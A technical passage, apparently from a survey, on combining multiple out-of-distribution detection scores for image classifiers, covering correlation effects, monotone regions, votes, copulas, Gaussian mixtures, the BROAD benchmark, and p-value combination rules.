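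*Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* describes a similar pattern in simulations of medical markers, where the benefit of a linear combination faded once the correlation reached about 0.7. With small samples, the best weights also varied widely from one sample to the next. The middle column also agrees with Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013), who prove in *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers* that, for Gaussian data, zero correlation is often less helpful than one might expect, and negative correlation helps when both markers rise with the disease.

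The relevant correlation is the one within each group, because pooling ID and OOD inputs gives a misleading figure. If two scores are uncorrelated within each group and both are 1.5 standard deviations higher on OOD inputs, their correlation in an equal mixture of the groups is 0.36, solely because of that shift. The lecture slides *Filter Methods Can Be Misleading*, from the course Introduction to Machine Learning, warn that two variables can look redundant when the classes are pooled and still separate the classes better together.

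### A score at chance that helps a great deal

In the right-hand column of the table, the second score has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs, so its AUROC is 50%. Yet with r = 0.8, the best rule over both scores reaches an AUROC of 96.1%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this rule detects 80% of OOD inputs, compared with 44% for the first score alone.

The weights S⁻¹m are proportional to (1, −0.8), so the best rule is

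declare x OOD if s₁ − 0.8 s₂ > τ.

Among ID inputs with a given s₂, s₁ averages 0.8 s₂. The rule subtracts this average from s₁ and uses the remainder. The subtraction removes the variation that the two scores share, so the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1. The shift of 1.5 is unchanged, so it is now 2.5 standard deviations.

The slides also include the general point that a variable can be useless alone but useful with another, and they cite *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) for details of such examples.

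For two Gaussian scores, one formula covers both columns of the table:

d² = m₁² + (m₂ − r m₁)² / (1 − r²)

The second term is the contribution of the second score. An ID input with a first score of m₁ has a second score of r m₁ on average. If the OOD shift m₂ equals that value, the second score adds nothing, however good it is alone. With r = 0.8 and m₁ = 1.5, this happens at m₂ = 1.2, where the second score alone has an AUROC of 80%. With the same r and m₁, a second score that has an AUROC of 50% alone raises the combined AUROC to 96.1%.

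The formula also explains a finding by Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building multi-marker algorithms for disease prediction*. They started from a study in which 27 further markers, many of them good predictors alone, barely improved on the main marker for ovarian cancer. They showed that a marker negatively correlated with the main one always increases the AUROC, even if it predicts little by itself. In the formula, a negative r makes m₂ − r m₁ positive whenever m₁ is positive and m₂ is not negative. They also found that a positively correlated marker is unlikely to add much, even if it is good alone. That holds when m₂ is close to r m₁, but the example with r = 0.8 and m₂ = 0 is a large exception.

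Ranking scores by individual AUROC and combining the top few can miss the best pair. Finding that pair requires data on how the scores are jointly distributed on OOD inputs.

### Should raising a score ever make an input look less OOD?

Under the rule s₁ − 0.8 s₂ > τ, raising an input's second score can make the detector accept it, even though a higher score means the input looks more unusual. For example, with a 5% false-alarm rate, τ is 0.99. The detector flags an input with scores (1.5, 0) because the left side is 1.5. If the second score rises to 1, the left side drops to 0.7 and the detector accepts the input.

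Novello and colleagues exclude such rules by considering only monotone regions, in which raising one score while the others stay fixed never changes a decision from OOD to ID. They call this constraint natural because each coordinate is itself an OOD score.

The constraint removes the whole gain in this example. A linear rule s₁ + w s₂ with w ≥ 0 still has a mean of 1.5 on OOD inputs, but its variance, 1 + 1.6w + w², is smallest at w = 0, so no linear rule with non-negative weights beats the first score alone. The plain sum (w = 1) has an AUROC of only 71%.

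Even with curved boundaries, the best monotone region is a threshold on s₁ alone, at every false-alarm rate. In a monotone region, the limit that s₁ must exceed can't rise as s₂ rises. Compared with a constant limit at the same false-alarm rate, a falling limit adds points with a high s₂ and a lower s₁, and gives up points with a low s₂ and a higher s₁. The likelihood ratio grows with s₁ − 0.8 s₂, so every point added has a lower ratio than every point given up. By the budget argument, this exchange loses detections.

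The constraint protects against OOD inputs that don't behave as the subtraction assumes. Suppose the detector uses s₁ − 0.8 s₂ and the OOD inputs shift both scores by 1.5. The AUROC is then 64%, well below the 85.6% of the first score alone. If only the second score shifts, the AUROC is 8%, so the detector usually ranks an OOD input as more normal than an ID input. An input with scores (6, 8) would pass, although ID inputs practically never reach either value. A monotone region that flags (3, 3) must also flag (6, 8). The constraint also leaves fewer shapes to choose from, which reduces the risk of overfitting a small calibration set.

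Relative Mahalanobis distance is the difference between two OOD scores, so a threshold on it is not a monotone rule over those two scores. The subtraction helped to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 but hurt detection on Textures. A detector can also use the difference as a separate coordinate. Novello and colleagues include it among their 28 scores, so their regions are monotone in relative Mahalanobis distance but not in the two distances used to compute it. How much the monotonicity constraint hurts detection therefore depends on which scores are included.

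### Scores that point the wrong way

Monotonicity assumes that OOD inputs tend to have higher scores, which is sometimes false. In tests by Novello and colleagues, the energy score with ASH, which removes small activations, had a far-OOD AUROC of 87.5% with ImageNet-200 as the ID dataset but 23.9% with CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 test, most OOD inputs scored lower than typical ID inputs, and a monotone region counts low scores as evidence that an input is ID. Reversing the score's sign would raise the AUROC to 76.1%, but we can only learn that it needs reversing by testing on OOD data.

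The direction can even depend on the kind of OOD input for the same network. Guille-Escuret and colleagues averaged the Mahalanobis distance over all layers of a vision transformer. The AUROC was 95.6% on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, but 26.1% on photographs that show two known classes, so neither the score nor its negative works for both. They also warn about multiplying a score by the length of the feature vector. This helps with new classes, whose features tend to be short, but may hurt with adversarial images (altered on purpose to fool the classifier), whose features may be unusually long.

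A region that surrounds the ID data can catch deviations in either direction. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted a density to the ID score vectors and flagged inputs where the density was low. With the transformer, this method reached 92.8% on the corrupted images and 73.3% on the two-class photographs. The flexibility hurt performance on the ResNet-50, where the ensemble chosen for that network reached 60.8% on the two-class photographs, compared with 67.5% for the softmax score alone.

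A similar choice arises in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel and a detector has to combine all the pixels' uncertainties into one number. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common method of averaging only the pixels above a fixed threshold because it is not monotone. With a threshold of 0.5, two pixels at 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.9, since only the first counts. If their uncertainties rise to 1.0 and 0.6, both count and the average falls to 0.8.

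Yet their own detector combines several such summary numbers using a density, which is not constrained to be monotonic. The two positions are compatible because a pixel's uncertainty has a clear direction, but some of the summaries do not. For example, there is no general reason for the fraction of the total uncertainty that lies along edges to rise rather than fall on an unfamiliar image.

### Every region shape is a bet

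Adding the scores is the simplest monotone rule, and Magesh and colleagues show that its performance depends heavily on the direction of the shift. In their example, the two scores are independent with variance 1, and the ID mean is (0, 0). If the OOD mean is (1, −1), the two shifts cancel and the sum has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. If the OOD mean is (1, 1), the sum does better than testing the scores separately.

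The table extends their example to give detection rates for four regions and four shifts. Each region has a 5% false-alarm rate, and each shift moves the mean by the same distance, √2. The separate tests follow their rule for two scores, which flags an input if either score is in its top 2.5% or both are in their top 5%.

| Region | Shift (1, 1) | Shift (1.41, 0) | Shift (1, −1) | Shift (−1, −1) |
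|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sum, s₁ + s₂ | 41% | 26% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Separate tests | 32% | 31% | 17% | 0.3% |
| High difference, s₁ − s₂ | 5% | 26% | 41% | 5% |
| Far from the centre in any direction | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |

No row is best in every column. The likelihood-ratio rule is the sum for the first column and the difference for the third. Separate tests do fairly well whenever at least one score rises. The circular region never fails completely, but some of its allowed false alarms come from directions in which no OOD inputs lie. Choosing a shape means guessing how OOD inputs will deviate, and ID data alone are not enough to check the guess.

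The circular region also corresponds to an assumption, namely that OOD score vectors are spread evenly over some large area. In that case p_OOD would be constant there, and the likelihood ratio would be highest where p_ID is lowest. The best region would then be everything outside the smallest area that holds 95% of the ID inputs. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) builds on this kind of result. In its setting, the minimum-volume set gives the most powerful test for the presence of anomalies. But values that are evenly spread on one scale are not evenly spread on a logarithmic one, so replacing a score by its logarithm can change which inputs a minimum-volume region flags. With a threshold on a single score, the flagged inputs stay the same because the logarithm preserves their ranking.

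A shift can also change the correlation between scores without changing their means. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ID inputs and 0 on OOD inputs, with the same means and variances. Each score alone is at chance, and every weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.5. Flagging inputs whose two scores differ by more than 1.24 in either direction detects 38% of the OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. This region is not monotone in the scores. When the covariances of the two groups differ, the likelihood ratio contains squares and products of the scores, so its boundary is generally curved. Finding even the best straight boundary then requires OOD data. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* quotes Su and Liu's formula for the weights of that boundary, (S_ID + S_OOD)⁻¹m, in which both m and S_OOD depend on the OOD distribution.

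On real images, Magesh and colleagues compared a vote with their own test, which can flag an input because of one very unusual score. Both used the same 9 or 11 scores, depending on the network, and the vote flagged an input when at least half of them exceeded their thresholds. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, their test detected more OOD inputs in all 16 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset, by 3 to 18 percentage points. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as OOD data, their test detected 97% of the OOD pictures, compared with 81% for the vote.

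Their analysis of individual scores suggests why. On that network, the Mahalanobis scores from layers 2, 3 and 5 often reacted to three of the OOD datasets but seldom to the house numbers, for which the scores from layer 4 were more useful. A vote works well when most of the scores deviate at once, and here often only a few did.

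## How is a decision region drawn from ID data alone?

Without OOD examples, the boundary has to be placed using the calibration set alone. Novello and colleagues compared four ways of drawing it. They used a quarter of OpenOOD's ID test images to draw each region, a quarter to choose which scores to combine, and half for the final test. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at most 2,500 points determined each boundary. OOD images influenced the choice of scores, but given that choice, the fit used only ID images.

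Scores come in different units, so it helps to replace each one by its rank. The rank uₖ of an input is the share of ID calibration inputs whose k-th score is no higher, so a rank of 0.95 means the input scores at least as high as 95% of them. With two scores, the ranks place every input in a square with sides of length 1. If the scores are independent on ID data, ID inputs spread evenly over this square, and the area of the region flagged as OOD equals the false-alarm rate.

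### Voting

In a vote, each score has its own threshold, which sets its individual false-alarm rate t. Novello and colleagues tried four rules for counting the votes. The table gives the false-alarm rate of the whole vote when t is 5% and the scores are independent.

| Rule | Flags an input when | 2 scores | 3 scores | 4 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | at least one score exceeds its threshold | 9.8% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
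| Loose majority | at least half do | 9.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Strict majority | more than half do | 0.25% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| All | every score does | 0.25% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |

The overall rate can be far from t, so a user must adjust t until the vote has the desired rate. If the scores are independent, an overall rate of 5% requires a t of 2.5% for "any" with two scores, 13.5% for a majority of three, and 22.4% for "all" with two scores. Real scores are usually correlated, which changes these values, but the user can find the right t by counting the vote's alarms on ID data.

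With two scores, a loose majority is the same as "any", so one extreme score is enough, but with three scores, two must be extreme. Adding a third score to a loose vote therefore changes the shape of the region as well as the information used to draw it. The two majority rules worked best in the experiments, with the loose one slightly ahead.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues for the "any" rule on the grounds that any fixed weighting of several detectors will do poorly on some kind of shift, and nobody knows the kind in advance. Its detector uses whichever component gives the strongest sign that an input is OOD. It then compares the strength of that sign with ID data again, because the higher of two independent ranks, scaled from 0 to 1, averages 2/3 on ID data instead of 1/2.

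### The joint distribution function

The second construction uses the joint cumulative distribution function of the ID scores:

F(y) = P(s₁ ≤ y₁, …, s_d ≤ y_d)

The simplest estimate is the share of calibration inputs that score no higher than y on every coordinate at once. The detector flags an input when this share exceeds a threshold τ.

Suppose the calibration set has five score vectors: (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 5). For a new input at (4.5, 4.5), four of the five are no higher on either score, so F is 0.8. For an input at (6, 2.5), only the first two qualify, so F is 0.4. With τ = 0.7, the detector flags the first input and accepts the second, even though the second input's first score is higher than any in the calibration set.

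This follows from a general limit. The inputs that are below y on every score are a subset of those below it on any one score, so

F(y) ≤ min(u₁, …, u_d).

An input that is extreme on one score and average on the other has an F of at most about 0.5. If the two scores are independent, F is the product of their ranks, u₁u₂, and the region u₁u₂ > c has area 1 − c + c log c. This area is 5% when c = 0.70, so an input with a rank below 0.70 on either score passes, whatever its other score is.

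The next table gives the detection rate for three shifts of the OOD mean. It uses the Gaussian setting from the previous section, with two independent scores of variance 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Region | Shift (1, 1) | Shift (1.41, 0) | Shift (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sum | 41% | 26% | 97% |
| Any | 31% | 31% | over 99% |
| All | 35% | 17% | 22% |
| Joint distribution function | 38% | 19% | 30% |

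The joint distribution function works well for scores that tend to rise together on OOD data. When only one of two scores rises, it can detect at most 30% of the OOD inputs, however large the shift, because the other score must also rank above 0.70, which happens by chance for 30% of inputs. It is therefore a softened version of the "all" rule, and a poor choice for two scores that each detect OOD inputs the other misses, such as the softmax score and the distance in the three-feature example.

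### Copulas

The third construction estimates the same function F with a formula instead of a count. A copula is a function C that turns the separate ranks into a joint probability:

F(y) = C(u₁, …, u_d)

The fit has two stages. The first models each score's own distribution, and the second models how the scores depend on one another. If the scores are independent, C is the product of the ranks. If they always rise and fall together, C is the smallest rank. Most copula families have a parameter that moves between such cases. For pairs of scores, Novello and colleagues chose the Frank copula,

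C(u₁, u₂) = −(1/θ) log[1 + (e^(−θu₁) − 1)(e^(−θu₂) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)]

For an input with ranks (0.9, 0.9), this gives 0.81 when θ is close to 0 (the independent case) and 0.83 when θ = 5, and it approaches 0.90 as θ grows.

For more than two scores, the copula that assumes independence did best, which the paper calls surprising because the scores are visibly dependent. However, it was compared only with the normal copula, because the other four of the paper's six copula families work only for pairs. The normal copula converts the ranks to normally distributed values and estimates a correlation for each pair of scores.

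The wrong assumption might also plausibly help, because a detector needs F only to put inputs in a good order, and a more accurate probability does not guarantee a better order. For example, if one input has ranks (0.99, 0.70) and another has ranks (0.80, 0.80), their products are 0.69 and 0.64, so the first looks more unusual. Under perfect dependence, C is the smallest rank, which is 0.70 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so the order is reversed. A copula with strong positive dependence therefore gives most weight to the lowest rank, while the product lets a high rank partly make up for a lower one.

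For the separate distributions they tried Gaussian, beta and uniform models, and the uniform model always did best. The maximum-likelihood fit of a uniform distribution runs from the smallest observed score to the largest. With the independent copula, the whole construction then reduces to a short formula:

F(y) = Πₖ (yₖ − minₖ) / (maxₖ − minₖ)

with each factor limited to the range from 0 to 1. This is a product of rescaled scores, and it needs only two numbers per score. A single extreme calibration image can stretch a score's scale, and the formula treats all values above the calibration maximum alike. It also differs from Fisher's method, which multiplies the tail probabilities 1 − uₖ, so that one very small factor can be enough for an alarm.

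### Centre-outward quantiles

In one dimension, sorting the scores tells us which are the most extreme 5%. Points in a plane have no natural order of this kind. Centre-outward quantiles create one by matching the calibration points to a reference shape that already has an order. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rescale each score to the range from 0 to 1, and place reference points evenly on nested arcs around the origin. With two scores these are quarter-circles, and with more scores they are the corresponding parts of spheres.
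2. Find the optimal transport plan, which matches the reference points to the calibration points at the lowest total squared distance.
3. Give each calibration point the average radius of the reference points matched to it. This radius is its quantile.
4. Draw the convex hull around all calibration points whose quantile is at most some level t.
5. Extend the hull towards the axes and the origin until the region outside it is monotone, and flag every input that falls outside.

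With one score, the optimal matching pairs the lowest score with the smallest radius, the next lowest with the next smallest, and so on, so the method gives ordinary quantiles.

In a small example with two scores, the reference points are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) on the inner arc, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the outer arc. The calibration points are (0.4, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). The optimal matching pairs the calibration points with the reference points in the order listed, so the first two have a quantile of 0.5 and the last two a quantile of 1. The point (0.2, 0.8) counts as extreme because of its second score alone. The joint distribution function at that point is only 0.5, because two of the four calibration points, including itself, have both scores no higher than its own.

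The accepted region is a rounded area near the origin, and an input falls outside it if it is very high on one score or fairly high on several. The construction is therefore a compromise between the "any" rule and the sum.

Extending the hull requires repeated projections onto fewer dimensions, and the computation grows faster than exponentially with the number of scores. For their reported results, Novello and colleagues therefore gave each new input the mean quantile of its five nearest calibration points instead. This is fast but does not guarantee monotonicity, since raising a score can bring an input closer to neighbours with lower quantiles. It also cannot distinguish between inputs that lie beyond the data in the same direction, because they share the same neighbours.

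### AUROC for a family of regions

A single region gives one false-alarm rate and one detection rate, which is one point on the ROC curve. Computing AUROC requires the whole curve, so each construction must define a nested family of regions A_t that runs from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing. For a vote, t is each score's individual false-alarm rate. For the joint distribution function and the copulas, t is the threshold on F, and for centre-outward quantiles, it is the quantile at which one draws the hull.

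For each t, one measures the share of ID test inputs and the share of OOD test inputs inside A_t. Plotting the OOD share against the ID share gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs outside A_t when t is chosen so that A_t contains 5% of the ID inputs.

Nested regions also define a single combined score, which ranks inputs by how late they drop out as the regions shrink. Inputs that drop out later are more unusual. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input drops out later than a random ID input. The combined score is an input's highest rank under the "any" rule, its lowest under "all", and its second highest under a loose majority of three or four scores.

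The constructions therefore order inputs differently. For example, given one input with ranks (0.99, 0.50) and another with ranks (0.85, 0.85), the "any" rule scores the first higher (0.99 against 0.85), while the product scores the second higher (0.72 against 0.50).

The curve depends only on measured shares, so an inaccurate model of the ID scores doesn't distort its false-alarm rates. A poorly fitting copula gives the boundary a worse shape, so the detector misses more OOD inputs. False alarms stay under control as long as the user sets the final threshold by counting held-out ID inputs rather than by relying on the copula's probabilities.

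### Flagging rare score vectors

All four constructions treat low scores as normal. Another approach estimates the density of ID score vectors and flags any input whose score vector falls in a low-density region, even if its scores are unusually low.

The idea came from a failure of generative models, which learn a probability density for images. They assign many OOD images a higher density than the training images. A point can have a high density and still be unusual. In a normal distribution in 100 dimensions, for example, the density is highest at the centre, but random draws almost always lie about 10 standard deviations away from it, so a point exactly at the centre is extremely untypical.

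*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) computes several statistics of each training image from such a model and estimates how common each value is. The first version of the method multiplies the separate densities of the statistics, which assumes that the statistics are independent. The second fits one boundary around all of them using a one-class support vector machine. The table compares the AUROC (in per cent) of both versions with that of two rules that use only the likelihood. One of these rules, the typicality test, flags an image whose likelihood is unusually far above or below the average.

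| ID data / OOD data | Low likelihood | Typicality test | Product of densities | Joint boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 6.4 | 87.0 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| Celebrity faces / CIFAR-10 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 86.1 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Digits / mirrored digits | 83.9 | 77.6 | 76.0 | 81.2 |

In the first row, most of the gain comes from flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, because the house numbers had unusually high likelihoods. In the second row, most of it comes from keeping the two terms of the model's log-likelihood separate instead of adding them. The CIFAR-10 images had unusual values of both terms, but these largely cancelled in the sum. The two terms separate the datasets easily when plotted against each other. The joint boundary also beats the product by nearly nine points here, so assuming independence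 can hurt performance, even though it did so well among the copulas.

In the last row, the two-sided rule detects fewer mirrored digits than a rule that flags only low likelihoods. Mirrored digits tend to have low likelihoods, and the two-sided rule uses some of its allowed false alarms on high ones. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, no version is much better than guessing.

### A Gaussian mixture of scores

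Guille-Escuret and colleagues applied the same principle to the scores of a classifier. They model the density of the ID score vector as a weighted sum of n Gaussian clouds:

p(s) = Σᵢ πᵢ N(s; mᵢ, Cᵢ)

where πᵢ is the weight of cloud i, mᵢ its centre and Cᵢ its covariance matrix. The OOD score is −log p(s). An algorithm called expectation-maximisation fits the clouds by repeating two steps. It computes how likely each calibration point is to belong to each cloud, and then updates the weights, centres and covariances from those probabilities.

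A single cloud with two scores of variance 1 and correlation 0.8 is enough to show what such a region can flag. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a score vector from the centre exceeds 6.0 for 5% of ID inputs. These are the distances of three inputs:

| Scores | Squared distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | ID |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 22.5 | OOD |
| (−3, −3) | 10 | OOD |

The second input is ordinary on each score, but the combination is rare because the two scores normally rise together. The third input looks more normal than almost any real ID input on both scores, as can happen when a classifier is unusually confident. Any monotone region that accepts the first input must also accept the other two.

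The mixture was fitted only to the images that the network classified correctly, out of 45,000 held-out ImageNet images, because misclassified images often have unusual scores. As a result, the detector also reacts to ordinary classification mistakes. With the vision transformer, it distinguished misclassified from correctly classified ImageNet images with an AUROC of 83%. Such alarms may be useful when a person checks doubtful cases, but in pure OOD detection they are false alarms.

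They used the same task to choose the number of clouds without OOD data. They tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and picked 10 because it was best at finding the classifier's mistakes. The choice made little difference to OOD detection. On the transformer, the average AUROC was 82.9% with one cloud, 83.7% with ten and 81.8% with twenty.

### The BROAD benchmark

BROAD, which Guille-Escuret and colleagues built for this work, uses ImageNet-1K as ID data and covers five kinds of shift with twelve datasets:

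- **New classes:** three sets of photographs of things outside the 1,000 training classes.
- **Adversarial perturbations:** ImageNet pictures with small pixel changes designed to fool a network. They used two attack algorithms and aimed each at a ResNet-50 and at a vision transformer. Both networks then faced all the altered pictures, including those aimed at the other network.
- **Synthetic images:** pictures of the training classes from two image generators.
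- **Corruptions:** blur, noise, snow and excess brightness, all at the highest strength.
- **Several classes at once:** the 2,000 two-class photographs that an earlier section described.

The next table gives the mixture's AUROC (%) for each kind of shift, next to that of the best single score. Each mixture combines eight scores.

| Kind of shift | Transformer, best single | Transformer, mixture | ResNet-50, best single | ResNet-50, mixture |
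|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 97.4 | 95.0 | 81.6 | 80.4 |
| Adversarial | 85.6 | 82.7 | 71.5 | 75.2 |
| Synthetic | 77.8 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 62.4 |
| Corruptions | 95.6 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| Several classes | 72.5 | 73.3 | 67.5 | 60.8 |
| Average over the five kinds | 77.6 | 84.4 | 71.9 | 73.9 |

The best single score differs from row to row, and nobody could have identified it in advance. The mixture beats the best single score in only three of ten cases, but its advantage is consistency. The last row compares the mixture with the single score that has the highest average, and the mixture gains 6.9 points on the transformer.

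On the ResNet-50 the gain over the best single score is much smaller, at 1.9 points. That score is SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class and averaged 71.9%. The 4.0 points given in the paper's text is the gain over ReAct, which clips large activations and averaged 69.8%.

The adversarial images are the clearest case of unusual confidence. One attack, aimed at the ResNet-50 itself, pushed the network so strongly towards a wrong class that the altered images scored as more normal than real ones, with an AUROC of 18.5% for energy and 30.8% for the softmax score. The mixture reached 89.2%, probably in part because it flags unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. That isn't the whole explanation, since the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer reached 88.2% alone.

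The mixture can also fail when only one of the eight scores is useful. With the ResNet-50, it had an AUROC of 47.7% on images from BigGAN, one of the two generators, while GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients, reached 75.7%.

The full mixtures of eight scores are also slow, taking 11 to 12 times as long as classifying the image. A version with five quickly computed scores added only 19% to 25% to the running time and averaged 82.7% on the transformer. On the ResNet-50 it averaged 72.3%, barely above SHE, which adds almost nothing to the running time.

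### Keeping the vector to identify the kind of shift

A decision region reduces the score vector to one of two labels, ID or OOD. Some applications also need to distinguish between kinds of OOD input, because a blurred picture may need sharpening, whereas a new kind of object may require retraining the model. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) keep the whole vector in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* to make this distinction as well.

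For any single score, some OOD distributions are indistinguishable from ID data. Two such distributions can also be indistinguishable from each other. The proof divides the inputs that share a score into two groups and constructs two distributions, each of which makes a different group more common. A vector of statistics reduces this problem because fewer inputs share all its values.

DISC takes its statistics from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. An earlier detector, DiffPath, used such a model to trace the path from an image to pure noise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) describes one version of DiffPath that summarizes the path with a single number and another that uses six, based on how fast the path changes and how much it bends. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (2026)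 re-implements the six-number version. It fits a Gaussian without correlations to the six numbers of ID images and flags images with low density, which is the mixture method with only one Gaussian.

DISC uses a longer vector. It adds noise to the image at each of several levels (20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet), uses the model to remove the noise, and compares the noisy image with the cleaned one. The comparisons cover pixel values, local structure, perceived similarity, texture and frequency patterns, and the stability of the model's internal activations.

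For ordinary OOD detection, Jaziri and colleagues fit an isolation forest to the ID vectors. The forest splits the space at random until each vector is separated from the rest, and treats vectors that need few splits as unusual. To identify the kind of shift, they either cluster the vectors or train a small network on labelled examples of each kind. Both methods need OOD inputs, so only the detection step uses ID data alone.

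The table gives their results as percentages. Each ID dataset is paired with five kinds of OOD input, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the kinds were equally common. For CIFAR-10, the kinds are adversarial images, mirrored images, images with a black patch, butterflies and handwritten digits.

| Input to the method | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: kind, clusters | CIFAR-10: kind, trained | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: kind, clusters | ImageNet: kind, trained |
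|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier score | 84.2 | 49.4 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| All classifier scores as a vector | – | 49.1 | 70.8 | – | 23.4 | 33.7 |
| DISC | 82.6 | 51.2 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 62.0 |

The middle row is the most relevant to score combination. On CIFAR-10, listing the ordinary scores side by side raised the trained network's accuracy from 53% to 71%, almost as high as DISC. Together, the scores therefore contain information about the kind of shift that no single score contains. On ImageNet, the same list reached only 34%, and the diffusion statistics were much better. However, plain Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than DISC on CIFAR-10. DISC is also slower, because the diffusion model has to run at every noise level.

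### Why the region gets worse as scores are added

A region that surrounds the ID data detects fewer OOD inputs with each uninformative score added, even if the ID density is known exactly. Suppose all scores are independent and Gaussian, and OOD inputs shift one score by three standard deviations and leave the others unchanged. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a two-sided rule on the shifted score alone detects 85% of the OOD inputs. The best-known surrounding region, a sphere around the ID mean, detects 77% with two scores, 66% with four and 53% with eight. Each extra score adds random variation to the distance from the centre, which makes the shift harder to detect.

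DISC shows the effect on real images. With ImageNet as ID data, its texture statistics alone detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 95.6%, compared with 80.1% for the full vector. For images with a black patch, the AUROCs were 89.8% and 76.7%. The full vector was still slightly better on average across all eight OOD datasets (72.8% against 71.0%), mainly because the texture statistics did much worse on butterflies (63.8% against 93.9%).

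Morningstar and colleagues report that their method works well even with uninformative statistics. The two findings are compatible if the shifts in their tests were large, because a spherical region loses little accuracy when the OOD inputs lie far outside it.

Estimation error adds to this loss, and its form depends on the construction. The joint distribution function is hard to estimate because few inputs are higher than others on every score at once. With independent scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold on F is 0.70 for two scores, 0.26 for four and 0.004 for ten. In a calibration set of 2,500 images, these thresholds correspond to about 1,750, 640 and 11 images. A count of 11 varies by about 3 from one sample to the next, so with ten scores the boundary depends largely on which images happen to be sampled. The threshold falls less steeply when the scores are positively correlated.

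A Gaussian mixture has more parameters to estimate. Each cloud needs a centre with d coordinates and a covariance matrix with d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. Including the clouds' weights, ten clouds require 149 numbers for four scores, 449 for eight, and 4,349 for all 28 scores that Novello and colleagues considered. With too many parameters, the clouds start to fit chance patterns in the calibration set, which may be why twenty clouds did worse than ten on BROAD.

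Centre-outward quantiles work less well in more dimensions because a fixed number of points becomes sparser. More new ID inputs fall outside the convex hull of the old ones, and an input's five nearest neighbours lie farther away, so their average quantile is less informative about that input. The product of rescaled scores avoids most of these problems because it estimates only two numbers per score, but adding scores still weakens the effect of a strong signal from just one of them. If the scores are independent and only one reacts to an OOD input, a region based on the product of the ranks detects at most 30% of such inputs with two scores and 16% with four, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

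## How are scores turned into p-values and combined, and what false-alarm rate can be guaranteed?

The p-value of a score is the probability that an ID input scores at least as high, so it is small when the rank used to draw the decision regions is close to 1. A detector estimates it from the calibration set. For example, if 30 of 1,000 calibration images have an energy at least as high as a new image's, the new image has an estimated energy p-value of 0.03.

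Like ranks, p-values put different scores on one scale. If 3% of ID inputs have an energy of −7 or higher and 20% have a squared distance of 600 or more, then an energy of −7 is more unusual than a squared distance of 600. On ID data, every score's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the score's own distribution.

A simpler method is to standardize each score by subtracting its ID mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Dadalto and colleagues point out that the scores' distributions can still differ in skewness and in the number of peaks. For example, 0.1% of values in a normal distribution lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8% in an exponential distribution. A standardized score of 3 is therefore much stronger evidence that an input is OOD when the score's ID distribution is normal than when it is exponential.

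The conversion to p-values also loses information. All inputs that score above every calibration example get the same p-value, no matter how far above they score.

### Rules for combining p-values

Statisticians developed rules for merging p-values long before OOD detection, mostly to pool the results of separate studies. According to the *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), R. A. Fisher's rule appeared in the 1932 edition of his textbook, and Stouffer's rule first appeared in a footnote to a 1949 study of soldiers. For k scores with p-values p₁, …, p_k, the main rules are these:

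- **Fisher** computes −2 Σ log pᵢ. If the p-values are independent, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom on ID data.
- **Stouffer** converts each p-value to a normal value, zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), and computes Σ zᵢ / √k. With independent p-values, the result has a standard normal distribution on ID data.
- **Tippett** uses the smallest p-value. The combined p-value is 1 − (1 − min pᵢ)ᵏ.
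- **Simes** sorts the p-values from low to high, multiplies the i-th by k/i, and takes the smallest result. An alarm can come from one very small p-value or from several fairly small ones.
- **Wilkinson** uses the r-th smallest p-value. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) notes that Tippett's rule is the case r = 1. Dadalto and colleagues use the name for the opposite extreme, the largest p-value.

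Wilkinson's rule is the same as a vote that requires at least r scores to exceed their thresholds.

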